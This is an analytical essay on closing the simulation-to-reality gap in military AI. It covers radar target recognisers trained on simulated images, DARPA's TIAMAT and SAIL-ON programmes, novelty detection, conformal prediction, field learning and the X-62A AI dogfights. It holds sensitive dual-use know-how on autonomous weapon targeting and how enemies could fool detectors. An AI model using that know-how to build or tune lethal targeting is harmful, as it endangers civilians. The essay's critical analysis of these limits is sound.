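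One remedy is to make simulated images look more like real ones with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One alters simulated images, and the other learns to distinguish the altered images from real ones. As both improve, the altered images come closer to the grain and reflections of real radar images. Two groups reached almost 95% accuracy this way. But the second network needs real images for comparison, and an earlier study by Camus's group found that the method could not correct images of a vehicle class absent from its training data. Stein and colleagues met a similar limit when their image editor was trained on few examples of multi-spectral camouflage. The method therefore works least well for new enemy vehicles, for which simulation is most needed.

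Domain randomisation needs no real images. It means training on simulations whose settings vary at random, so that reality looks like one more variant. The technique comes from robotics. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, express the idea by dividing an image's features into those that hold in every setting, $Z_{da}$, and those peculiar to one setting, $Z_{ds}$. With $Y$ for the vehicle's class, the aim is to learn from

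$$P(Z_{da}, Y) = \int P(Z_{da}, Z_{ds}, Y)\, dZ_{ds}$$

The integral averages over the peculiar features. For example, if the background's brightness varies at random for every vehicle, the network cannot use it to identify them. Kim and colleagues varied the brightness and grain of the background but kept the vehicle's brightest points largely intact. On SAMPLE, eight network designs scored between 36% and 79% without this treatment and between 88% and 95% with it. The treated networks did nearly as well when the researchers pasted the real vehicles onto other real backgrounds. This is good evidence that randomisation makes a network depend less on the background, but the simulated vehicles were SAMPLE's close copies of the real ones.

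Camus and colleagues' 2022 study is a harder test, because its computer models did not match the vehicles. For each image, the researchers randomly changed the radar's resolution, the brightness and texture of the background, the electronic noise and the vehicle's position. They also deleted some of the vehicle's brightest points. The table shows how the score on real MSTAR images rose as they added each technique.

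| Training method | Accuracy, background brightness guessed badly | Accuracy, background brightness guessed well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19% | 24% |
| With random shifts of position | 26% | 43% |
| With domain randomisation as well | 50% | 50% |
| With adversarial training as well | 67% | 67% |
| With a larger network as well | 73% | 73% |
| With averaging as well | 75% | 75% |

Without domain randomisation, a developer has to choose one background brightness for the simulation. When the training included random shifts, a bad choice lowered performance by 17 points. Randomisation removed the need to choose and performed better than the good choice. Adversarial training, which slightly alters training images in the way most likely to cause an error, added another 16 points.

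Domain randomisation covers only the settings a developer thought to vary, within the ranges the developer chose, so it does not guarantee performance in the field. None of the random changes in 2022 turned a turret or removed a fuel barrel, and in 2026 the group still listed both as future work.

### Two simulators with different errors

Simulators have to simplify how radar waves reflect from a tank, because an exact calculation is too slow to repeat thousands of times. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of simplification matters in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*. Most of them work at Scalian DS, a French firm that developed both simulators in the study.

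The older simulator, MOCEM, searches a computer model of the vehicle for shapes that give strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners of two or three faces, and calculates each echo from a formula. It detects even small parts of the model, but it ignores echoes that don't come from one of these shapes. The newer simulator, Salsa, fires a dense grid of rays at the vehicle and follows each through up to five bounces. It needs no list of shapes, but it can miss small parts if the rays are too far apart.

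Each simulator received the same ten models from the internet, with the same surface materials. The researchers trained networks with ADASCA, their combination of domain randomisation and adversarial training, and tested them on the 3,203 real MSTAR images. Networks trained on MOCEM's images reached 80.6% accuracy, and those trained on Salsa's reached 86.4%. Since almost everything else was the same, the difference of nearly six points depended on how the simulator handled reflections.

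Training on both sets of images raised the score to 87.9%. The hope was that two simulators with different errors would together cover more of what real images look like. The gain over Salsa alone was 1.6 points, or about 50 test images, so the second simulator probably did not help with most of the remaining errors. Both simulators approximate how waves travel and reflect in the same basic way, and both worked from the same imperfect models.

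Some of the errors would matter little in war. The networks misclassified 20% of T-72s as T-62s, but both are tanks, and counting them as one class gives an accuracy of 92.1%. For distinction, it would be far more useful to know how often a network mistakes a truck for a tank than how often it confuses two tanks, but overall accuracy weights both errors equally.

Years of work on the same test images may also have produced methods that suit MSTAR in particular. Camus and colleagues report similar results in a blind trial with other vehicles and another radar. The team that trained the networks had never seen the test images. This is the best evidence that the methods work beyond MSTAR, though the paper gives no figures for the trial.

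### A few centimetres of ground

The group's next study, which used Salsa alone, examined the effect of the ground under the vehicle, which a developer might easily leave out of a simulation. The upright side of a vehicle and the ground beneath it form a corner. A pulse can hit the side, bounce down to the ground and return to the radar, or travel the same path in reverse. On smooth ground this double bounce gives a strong echo in a narrow range of directions. Rough ground breaks up the echo, so the same vehicle shows a different pattern of bright points on grass than on tarmac.

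Camus and colleagues used Salsa to make 21,600 images of the ten vehicles, then made them again over different ground, keeping the vehicles, viewing angles and training method the same. Networks trained on images without reflections between vehicle and ground scored 77.9% on the real MSTAR images. Perfectly flat ground raised the score to 79.4%. With nine kinds of rough ground, the score ranged from 82.3% to 86.4%, so a developer who included rough ground could still lose four points by choosing the wrong kind. The bumps were typically 1.2 centimetres high on the best surface and 1 centimetre high on the worst, but they were much more spread out on the worst. Whether the ground was dry or wet made little difference.

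Each score is an average over only three networks, so some of the smaller differences between surfaces may be chance. The seven-point gap between flat ground and the best rough ground is less likely to be. A network trained over flat ground has presumably learned to rely on strong double-bounce echoes, which real soil weakens or scatters.

The researchers then made 30 versions of every image with different ground surfaces and materials, for a total of 648,000. This took less than four hours on one graphics card. Single networks trained on the varied images averaged 86.5% on MSTAR, almost the same as those trained on the best single surface. Averaging the outputs of five networks raised the score to 87%. The rise from 86% to 87% therefore came more from the averaging than from the extra images. The extra images let a developer reach the best score without knowing the ground in advance, which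 is an advantage for an army that may fight anywhere.

The vehicles in MSTAR apparently all stood in the same field, so it cannot be used to check whether these networks would work on varied ground. Camus and colleagues tested this on more simulated images instead. Networks trained on one surface lost 3.7 points of accuracy on average when the surface changed, while those trained on all nine surfaces averaged 93.6% across them. The simulated ground had bumps but no trees, walls or ditches. Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, and Liu and colleagues found the same with ten kinds of network, which scored between 13% and 34% in a city, a factory and woodland after training on open ground. A network that works on simulated bumps may therefore still fail beside a real building.

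### What theory can promise

It would help to have a formula that predicts accuracy in the field from things that a developer can measure beforehand. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. It applies to recognisers that choose between two classes, such as military and civilian. The "source" is where the training images come from, here the simulation, and the "target" is where the recogniser will work, not something to attack. For any recogniser $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$,

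$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error rate in the field. The first term on the right is the error rate in simulation, which a developer can measure. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the two sets of images using pairs of recognisers from the family. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs, between how often the two recognisers disagree in simulation and how often they disagree in the field. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of simulation error and field error that any single recogniser in the family can achieve.

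The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the recogniser with the lowest joint error.

1. In the field, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in the field at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than in simulation.
3. In simulation, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the simulation error of $h$, half the divergence, and the errors of $h^*$ in both places, which together are $\lambda$.

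A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled field images by training a network to tell them from simulated ones. A drone on a reconnaissance flight could collect plenty of such images. If the network does no better than guessing, the divergence is small. If it can always tell the two apart, half the divergence can reach 1, and the upper bound on the error rate is then 100% or more, which makes it uninformative.

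The best joint error, $\lambda$, cannot be estimated in this way, because it includes errors in the field, and counting those requires the true labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of all images show pickup trucks, that the simulated images look exactly like the real ones, and that the simulation labels every pickup "military". In one town an armed group uses all the pickups for its attacks, and in another they all belong to farmers. A network that has learned the simulation perfectly makes no errors in the first town but is wrong about 30% of the images in the second. The simulation error and the divergence are zero for both towns, but $\lambda$ is 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second, where any recogniser must be wrong about the pickups either in simulation or in the field. The unlabelled images from the two towns are identical, so no calculation on them can tell the towns apart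 without information about who is using the trucks.

Once people have labelled enough field images to estimate $\lambda$, they can count the recogniser's errors on those images directly. The bound helps explain why a recogniser fails, but it cannot replace a field test.

Researchers usually assume that $\lambda$ is small, though *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring it. The assumption is reasonable for vehicle types, since a T-72 has the same label in simulation and in the field, and a good enough network could probably recognise it in both. It is much less reasonable for lawful status, which can change while the image stays the same. Forcing a network to treat simulated and real images alike does not solve the problem. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which features learned this way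 had a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pretrained network. Some newer bounds, such as one in *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024), replace $\lambda$ with another error that also depends on the true labels in the field.

### Ten vehicles and nothing else

All the MSTAR scores measure how well a recogniser picks which of ten vehicles is in an image, when the vehicle is always one of the ten. This is a closed-world test, even when the training images are simulated and the test images are real. The closest thing to a civilian vehicle is the bulldozer, which the networks trained on both simulators recognised 99% of the time. There are no buses, tractors or ambulances. A network with ten possible answers would give a bus one of the ten names, and the MSTAR scores do not measure how often that would happen or how confident the network would be.

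Shaya suggests a simple precaution for gaps in a set of reference images. Because the radar's viewing angle is known, the system can refer an image to a human analyst whenever the nearest reference images of a possible vehicle come from a very different angle. This would catch a T-72 that nobody had recorded from above, but not a vehicle missing from the set altogether. Recognising such inputs is a separate problem.

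These results therefore do not include a false positive rate. Readers cannot calculate it from the 88% accuracy, because only a test that includes protected objects can show how many of them the system marks.

Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test by combining their 40 civilian types with MSTAR's ten military ones. The best network identified the right type 85% of the time. But the two sets come from different radars, decades and countries, and the newer images are more than twice as sharp. A network could learn to separate military from civilian vehicles by the look of the image alone, much as networks have learned to identify MSTAR's vehicles from the grass around them. Ruling that out would require images of both kinds of vehicle taken by the same radar on the same ground.

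## Adapting to conditions nobody simulated

Researchers who train a radar recogniser on simulated images can vary only the conditions they think of, such as the ground under a tank. DARPA has funded two programmes on this problem. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which began in 2019 and has ended, studied how software should respond when its surroundings change unexpectedly. The newer TIAMAT (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) is based on the premise that robots trained in many rough simulations will cope better with a place that none of the simulations reproduced.

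### Many rough simulations instead of one accurate one

Developers usually respond to a simulation-to-reality gap by building a more accurate simulator. According to DARPA's web page for its Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT) programme, training a military system that way can take months or even years, and the result is still brittle in unfamiliar surroundings. Noorani and colleagues contrast that training time with the Air Force's 24-hour planning window, and argue that a policy trained in one detailed simulator overfits to that simulator's physics. TIAMAT's hypothesis is that training in many low-fidelity simulations, plus a few accurate ones, will let a robot adapt to a new place within a day.

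Domain randomisation also relies on variety, but it usually varies the settings of a single simulator. TIAMAT's teams train across simulators as different as a flat grid of squares and a physics engine, linked only by semantic anchors, which are concepts that stay the same across environments that look and behave differently. Noorani and colleagues give the example of doors, which vary in design but all provide access. Traffic laws and logical formulas can also be anchors, and DARPA's page mentions rules of engagement. A user can define the anchors, or software can infer them from what the robot observes.

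The robot's behaviour in environment $i$ can be written as $\pi(\phi_i(x))$, where $\phi_i$ translates an observation $x$ into anchors, such as "closed door, two metres ahead", and the policy $\pi$ chooses an action from them. If $\pi$ has learned in several simulators that doors lead to rooms, it should also work in a real building, provided that the $\phi_i$ for that building recognises its doors.

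For a weapon, most of the difficulty would then lie in $\phi_i$. The rule against attacking a person who is surrendering is the same in every war, and a policy could learn it in a very crude simulation. But the weapon would also have to recognise surrender, for example through smoke with an infrared camera, and crude simulations contain no examples of what that looks like.

### TIAMAT's competitions and early results

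DARPA divided the programme into two 18-month phases, the first for transfer between simulators and the second for transfer to real machines. More than a dozen teams take part. In one competition, a robot must search a place it has never seen for objects described only loosely in a written instruction. In the first phase, each team gets an hour to explore two new simulated environments, one indoors and one outdoors, and then receives a new instruction for each. In the second phase, a four-legged robot does the task at an undisclosed location after eight hours of practice there. Scores depend on whether the robot found the right objects, how accurately it reported their positions and how long the team needed to adapt it.

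The other competition uses driverless racing cars, whose software must adapt quickly to changes in conditions such as tyre grip. Indy Autonomous Challenge (2024), the non-profit that runs the cars, said software would have to work in simulation before it drove on a real track.

DARPA's page gives no results for either competition, but one team, mainly at the University at Buffalo, has published its own runs of the search tasks in *VL-Nav* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2025). In one task, the robot is told that rain is forecast and asked to find an umbrella, a suitable jacket and shoes. The system keeps a map of rooms and objects, breaks the instruction into smaller searches and compares stored pictures of the most likely objects with the request. It succeeded in 79% of 96 simulated runs, with success rates ranging from 75% at a campsite and a factory to 87.5% in one of the apartments. Four existing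 methods scored between 0% and 25%, but they were at a disadvantage because they were designed for instructions that name the object.

On a real wheeled robot, the system succeeded in 86% of searches. These tasks were easier because the instructions described the object directly, for example as a tall white bin. The results are good, but they do not test DARPA's hypothesis about rough simulations, because the system's knowledge of umbrellas and rain came from large vision and language models already trained on huge collections of pictures and text.

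### A rough simulator tested on a real robot

Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, came closer to testing the hypothesis, although they worked in a university laboratory outside TIAMAT and used one rough simulator per task instead of many. Their simulator represented a two-legged NAO robot as a single point sliding across a floor. They trained policies in it and then had the real robot use them to walk through a maze. For a second task, the simulator included a simple ball, and the real robot had to kick a real ball into a goal.

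| Training | Reached the end of the maze | Scored a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rough simulator, unchanged | 27% | 7% |
| Real data without the simulator | 17% | 5% |
| Rough simulator with simple domain randomisation | 33% | 12% |
| Rough simulator with broader domain randomisation | 50% | 40% |
| Rough simulator corrected with real data | 73% | 56% |

To correct the simulator, the researchers recorded the real robot's movements. For each recorded step, they put the simulated point in the same position, gave it the same command and compared where the two ended up. They then trained a network to predict the difference. The network needed the robot's recent history because a steady robot and one about to fall over can have the same position and speed. A recent sharp turn, for example, suggests that the robot may be unsteady.

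The rough simulator helped, since the same real data gave much worse results without it, but the simulator alone did not produce a policy that transferred well. Deng and colleagues also warn that if a simulator leaves out too much, recent history may not make up for it. In their tests with a simulated humanoid, policies from the crudest simulator fell over almost at once unless the researchers corrected the simulator with data from the target environment.

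The correction for the maze needed 50 recorded walks. An army could collect similar data on how its drone flies in cold air or strong wind, but it cannot rehearse an attack in a town the enemy holds. The method is therefore much better suited to correcting how a weapon moves than how it recognises people and vehicles.

### SAIL-ON: detecting, characterising and adapting

DARPA (2019) cited surprise enemy moves, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as reasons for the SAIL-ON programme when announcing it. USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), an article from one of the universities involved, reports that work began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023.

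SAIL-ON divided the response to a novelty into detecting that something has changed, characterising the change, and adapting so that performance recovers. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Each came in easy, medium and hard versions. In war, a new object might be an unknown type of drone, a new rule might be a ceasefire line, and a new goal might be to draw fire onto a hospital. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), Chadwick, Chao and colleagues set out to map military surprises onto the programme's categories so that the US Navy could test SAIL-ON's software in military settings.

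The tests used games and other simulated tasks. In a typical trial, the software does a series of ordinary tasks, then the evaluators change something without warning and keep the change for the rest of the series. *NovPhy* (2023) describes the standard measures. One is the share of trials in which the software correctly detects the change, with false alarms on normal tasks counted against it. Another is the detection delay, the number of changed tasks up to and including the one on which the software raises the alarm, so the best possible delay is 1. Adaptation is measured as the area under a curve of success over time.

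Software can recognise a change without coping with it, or the reverse, so it helps to measure detection and performance separately. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an evaluation of a program that plays the board game Monopoly, run by a separate team that DARPA funded. Each trial was 100 games against three simple opponents, and the evaluators changed the game partway through. Without any change, the program won 76% of its games. Across nine combinations of novelty type and difficulty, it detected between 32% and 90% of the changes. In the combination where it won least often, it detected 48% of the changes but won only 29% of its games, little better than the 25% that each of four equal players would win. In another, it detected only 32% of the changes but won 82% of its games.

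Detecting a change several games late does little harm in Monopoly, but a weapon that destroys itself in its first attack has no later task in which to use what it detected. It could still warn other weapons if it had a working radio link.

### Strategies under changed rules

SAIL-ON also funded a February 2026 study of what happens to software that cannot adapt. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li kept every strategy fixed because an army or company may be unable to update a system quickly once it is in use. They began with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

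Thirty strategies played one another for 100 rounds under these payoffs and again under 20 altered sets. A strategy's score under an altered set was its average result against the other 29:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \neq i} A(i,m)$$

Here $n$ is the number of strategies and $A(i,m)$ is the share of games that strategy $i$ wins against strategy $m$. For 27 of the 30, the average score across the altered games differed from the original score at the 99% confidence level.

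That figure overstates the problem, because the test counts gains as well as losses, and in at least two of the altered games every strategy scores the same whatever it does, which pulls strong and weak strategies towards the middle. The differences between strategies are more informative. Always cooperating and always defecting scored from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs, while "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous move, varied far less. A strategy that responds to what happens depends less on its designer's assumptions.

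The effect of a change had little to do with its size. Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed no scores, because the same choices remained best. Swapping the 10 and the 0 was among the most disruptive changes, because it made cooperation the better choice whatever the opponent did. A monitor that checked only for unusual numbers would have rated the harmless multiplication as more serious than the swap.

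Kejriwal and colleagues also tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes, and the player that chose its moves at random had the highest average score. They suggest that a change of rules cannot easily harm a player with no pattern, but the results may reflect weak opponents more than robustness. Six of the other nine strategies fold whenever an opponent bets everything, which the random player sometimes does, and the random player was already easily beating one of the more elaborate strategies before any rule changed.

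### How a detector decides that an input is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection applies the first of SAIL-ON's abilities to single inputs, such as camera images. It works in three steps.

1. For each image $x$, software calculates a score $s(x)$ for how familiar the image is. The simplest choice is the recogniser's highest class probability, though networks often give wrong answers with high probability. Other scores measure how close the image is to the training images, using the features that the network computes from them.
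2. Developers choose a threshold $\tau$, usually with familiar images that they kept out of training. If 5% of these score below the threshold, the detector will raise a false alarm on about 5% of familiar images.
3. In the field, the system raises an alarm whenever $s(x) < \tau$.

With $P$ for the distribution of familiar images and $N$ for that of novel ones, the two error rates are

$$\text{false alarms} = \Pr_P[s(x) < \tau], \qquad \text{missed novelties} = \Pr_N[s(x) \geq \tau]$$

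Raising the threshold means the system misses fewer unfamiliar objects but raises more false alarms. Suppose a drone sees 200 vehicles of familiar types and 10 of types missing from its training set (these numbers are invented). At one threshold, it raises 10 false alarms and misses 4 of the new vehicles. At a higher threshold, it misses only 1 but raises 40 false alarms. If a missed vehicle is an ambulance, the recogniser may label it an armoured vehicle without any alarm.

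Developers can measure false alarms before deployment because they have plenty of familiar images. To measure how often a detector misses unfamiliar objects, they need examples of the unforeseen things the weapon will meet, so they normally substitute objects they left out of training, such as buses. A detector that flags 95% of buses may flag far fewer improvised ambulances, particularly ones built from a familiar type of military truck.

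Detecting an unfamiliar input is also different from detecting a wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a car built to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but may have too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough images of it, and a detector that compares new images with the training set could treat that sign as familiar.

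### What a weapon could do after an alarm

The detector only raises an alarm, so someone has to decide in advance what the weapon does next. Hodge and colleagues treat this decision as part of deploying the system. The main options are to continue the mission without attacking that object, hand the decision to a person, or abort the mission.

Abstaining is usually the safest choice for a drone looking for vehicles to attack, because a drone that holds fire can't hit an ambulance by mistake. Abstaining also fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. But when an air-defence battery holds fire, it can get the people it protects killed. A Patriot that abstained whenever a track looked unusual would have spared friendly jets, but it might have let through a missile that arrived from an odd angle.

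Handing a decision to a person requires a working radio link, enough time and a person who can get information the machine lacks. Jamming often cuts the link, and is one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little outside information. A missile in its final dive cannot wait for an answer, although a loitering drone can circle while it waits.

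Aborting means returning, landing or destroying the weapon somewhere harmless. A drone without enough fuel to fly home must find an empty place to come down, using the same sensors and software that have just produced or received unfamiliar inputs. Aborting makes most sense when many inputs look strange, which suggests that the weapon has left its operating envelope or that a sensor has failed.

The enemy can exploit all three responses. If unusual paint makes a weapon abstain, tank crews will use it. Commanders whose weapons keep returning unused will want a lower threshold, which would also let more unfamiliar civilian vehicles pass as known ones. Tests at the original threshold would be of little use in predicting the detector's performance at the new one.

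### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction gives engineers a guarantee instead of a threshold chosen by judgement. It outputs a set of possible classes that contains the true class with a probability the engineers choose, such as 90%.

In the simplest version, developers take 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image they calculate a misfit score, which measures how poorly the true class fits the network's output. The score could be, for example, one minus the probability the network gave that class. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a cut-off, $q$. For a new image, the set contains every class whose misfit score is at most $q$. A cautious design would let the weapon attack only if every class in the set were military.

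The proof depends on the images being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new image could just as well have been any of the original 99. The new image's true misfit score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls within the lowest 90 places with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the set contains the true class. In general, with $n$ images and an accepted error of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, and

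$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for image $x$ and $y$ is the true class. The network can be a poor one and the guarantee still holds, though a poor network will produce large, unhelpful sets.

If the 99 images come from a summer range and the new one from a winter battlefield, the images are not exchangeable and the proof no longer applies. Coverage might stay at 90% or fall to 40%, and the method does not indicate which. Some versions correct for a shift, but they require information about how it changed the probabilities of different inputs. An enemy who chooses what the sensor sees also breaks exchangeability. If the true class is missing from the list of classes, no prediction set can contain it.

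Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average. If 950 of 1,000 vehicles are military and 50 are civilian, 90% coverage allows 100 errors, which could include all 50 civilian vehicles. Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, but this requires enough labelled images of civilian vehicles and still assumes that civilian vehicles in the field resemble the ones in those images.

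### Why no detector works for every novelty

Better detectors cannot, in general, remove the need for such assumptions. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) examines algorithms that learn only from familiar, labelled data. Detection is learnable, in the paper's sense, if an algorithm's error approaches that of the best available detector as the training set grows. The paper proves that, for all but trivial families of detectors, no algorithm achieves this for every possible combination of familiar and novel data.

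Suppose a detector is meant to flag unfamiliar objects, and its training set includes some canvas-covered trucks. In one war, every canvas-covered truck is of a familiar type. In another, most are a new field ambulance that looks the same from above. The training images are identical for both wars, so the algorithm produces the same detector. If it flags canvas-covered trucks as unfamiliar, it does badly in the first war, and if it passes them as familiar, it does badly in the second. More training images would not help, because they contain no information about which war is coming.

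The theorem rules out a detector that needs no assumptions about the novelties it will meet, but a given detector may still work in a given place. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, novel and familiar ones never overlap, and the family of detectors is rich enough. Assumptions about novelties are easier to defend for a camera on a factory line than in war, where an enemy can look for novelties that violate them.

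### Learning after deployment

If nobody can prepare a system for every new situation, the system could instead learn from those it meets. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that such a system should get better at handling adverse events by experiencing them, as an immune system does.

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attempt to let robots keep learning after deployment. The company Skylark Labs led the work, with researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and the intended uses include clearing explosives and searching collapsed buildings. The main networks stay frozen after training, and everything the robot learns in the field goes into a separate memory of skills. When the robot faces a slightly unfamiliar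 case, it adjusts the nearest stored skill to the new scene. If the system judges that the attempt succeeded, it stores the adjusted skill as a new entry. This happens on the robot, with no retraining and no operator labelling the result.

Field learning raised the success rate on a series of varied tasks from 74.0% to 87.9%. In simulation, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points as the robots learned new ones, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning large models. These are strong results for small departures from what a robot already knows, such as a heavier load or a thermos instead of a cup. Singh and colleagues exclude open-world novelty, so a task unlike any stored skill remains unsolved.

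The method also depends on the robot detecting whether it succeeded. A robot can check that it is holding a thermos, but a weapon often cannot check that it hit a lawful target, so it could store a mistaken strike as a success.

### Why each update weakens earlier tests

A test provides evidence about the version of the software that took it. Call that version $f_0$, and let $f_k$ be the version after $k$ updates. For any one image, $f_k$ can be wrong only if $f_0$ was wrong or at least one update changed the answer. For images from a fixed distribution, therefore,

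$$\Pr[f_k(x) \neq y] \leq \Pr[f_0(x) \neq y] + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr[f_i(x) \neq f_{i-1}(x)]$$

Suppose a recogniser made no errors on 3,000 test images. Its developers can then say with 95% confidence that its error rate under those conditions is below about 0.1%. If they then make 50 updates, each changing the answer for 0.1% of images, the original test can only support a limit of about 5.1% on the final version's error rate. The updates may have made the recogniser more accurate, but the developers cannot tell that from the original test.

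The developers can measure how often answers change by running both versions on unlabelled recorded images, but they need labels to find out whether the changes were improvements. Averages can also hide the changes that matter most. If ambulances make up 1% of a test set, a recogniser can start misclassifying half of them while its overall accuracy falls by only 0.5 percentage points.

Singh and colleagues freeze the main networks, which should keep many outputs unchanged, and they offer proofs, under stated assumptions, that each new memory has only a local effect. This is an advantage over retraining the whole network. But the updates change behavior near the limits of the system's training, where the original tests provided the least evidence. And if 100 drones in a fleet learn separately, they become 100 different systems, so testing one no longer amounts to testing the others.

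*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute article in Homeland Security Newswire, similarly argues that certification establishes only that a system met its requirements under certain conditions at a certain time. A legal weapons review that relied on the original tests would have the same weakness. The article adds that an enemy can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data from which a weapon learns.

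An army could collect field data but leave the deployed software unchanged until testers had checked a new version. The test results would still apply to the software in use, but the weapon would adapt more slowly, and a new enemy tactic might work for weeks. A faster option would be to update the weapon in the field but allow only changes that make it more cautious. If updates can only remove cases from those the weapon would attack, the false positive rate cannot rise for any given mix of people and objects. An enemy could still exploit this rule by showing the weapon misleading examples until it stopped attacking real tanks.

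## The X-62A test jet and what a flight-safety guarantee covers

Developers can also let a learned system change while keeping a fixed safeguard around it. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a simpler, checkable component monitors a complex controller and overrides it near a safety limit. The US Air Force relies on runtime assurance to let learned software fly the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The X-62A's flights are also among the best public evidence of how a learned controller performs when it moves from simulation to a real aircraft.

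### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to automate dogfighting, air combat close enough for pilots to see each other. Developers used reinforcement learning to train agents, the programs that fly the aircraft. An agent tries manoeuvres in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results and becomes more likely to choose the actions that earned more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, ACE's agents trained through "billions" of simulations.

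In August 2020, eight teams entered their agents in a simulated tournament. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning agent, from a small Maryland company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot flying in virtual reality. The agent won all five dogfights.

DARPA's programme manager called the simulation a "limited environment", and some of its limits favoured the software. Aviation Today (2020) noted that Heron's agent had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the simulations in which ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots also had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a turn that might have broken a real jet. The developers added such a rule before the live flights.

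AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Four developers each uploaded their own software, and the jet flew over several days against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It does not describe or quantify them.

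### The dogfights of 2023

In September 2023, an agent in the X-62A fought a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the dogfights as the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered that distance in little more than a second. The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

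By then the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, while the official count runs to September 2023, the month of the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they also loaded new software while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in mid-air.

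Officials have not released the score, citing national security. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not say whether the test was live or simulated. Without live results to compare with the simulated ones, outsiders cannot calculate the simulation-to-reality gap. The 2023 flights are good evidence that a learned agent can, under supervision, fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident, but much weaker evidence of how well it would fight.

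### What changed when the agents left the simulator

After the dogfights, ACE's programme manager told reporters that gaps remained between simulated and real tests. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, gives the most specific public example in *Autonomy for the World*. In early flights, its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a problem that the simulated results had apparently not revealed. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the target, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

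The X-62A was also an unusually easy aircraft to transfer agents to from simulation. Its flight controls let an agent send commands as if it were still flying the simulated jet. In any F-16, a flight-control computer turns each movement of the stick into many small corrections to the control surfaces, which keep the unstable airframe steady. ACE's agents used the stick, rudder and throttle, so this computer still stabilised the jet.

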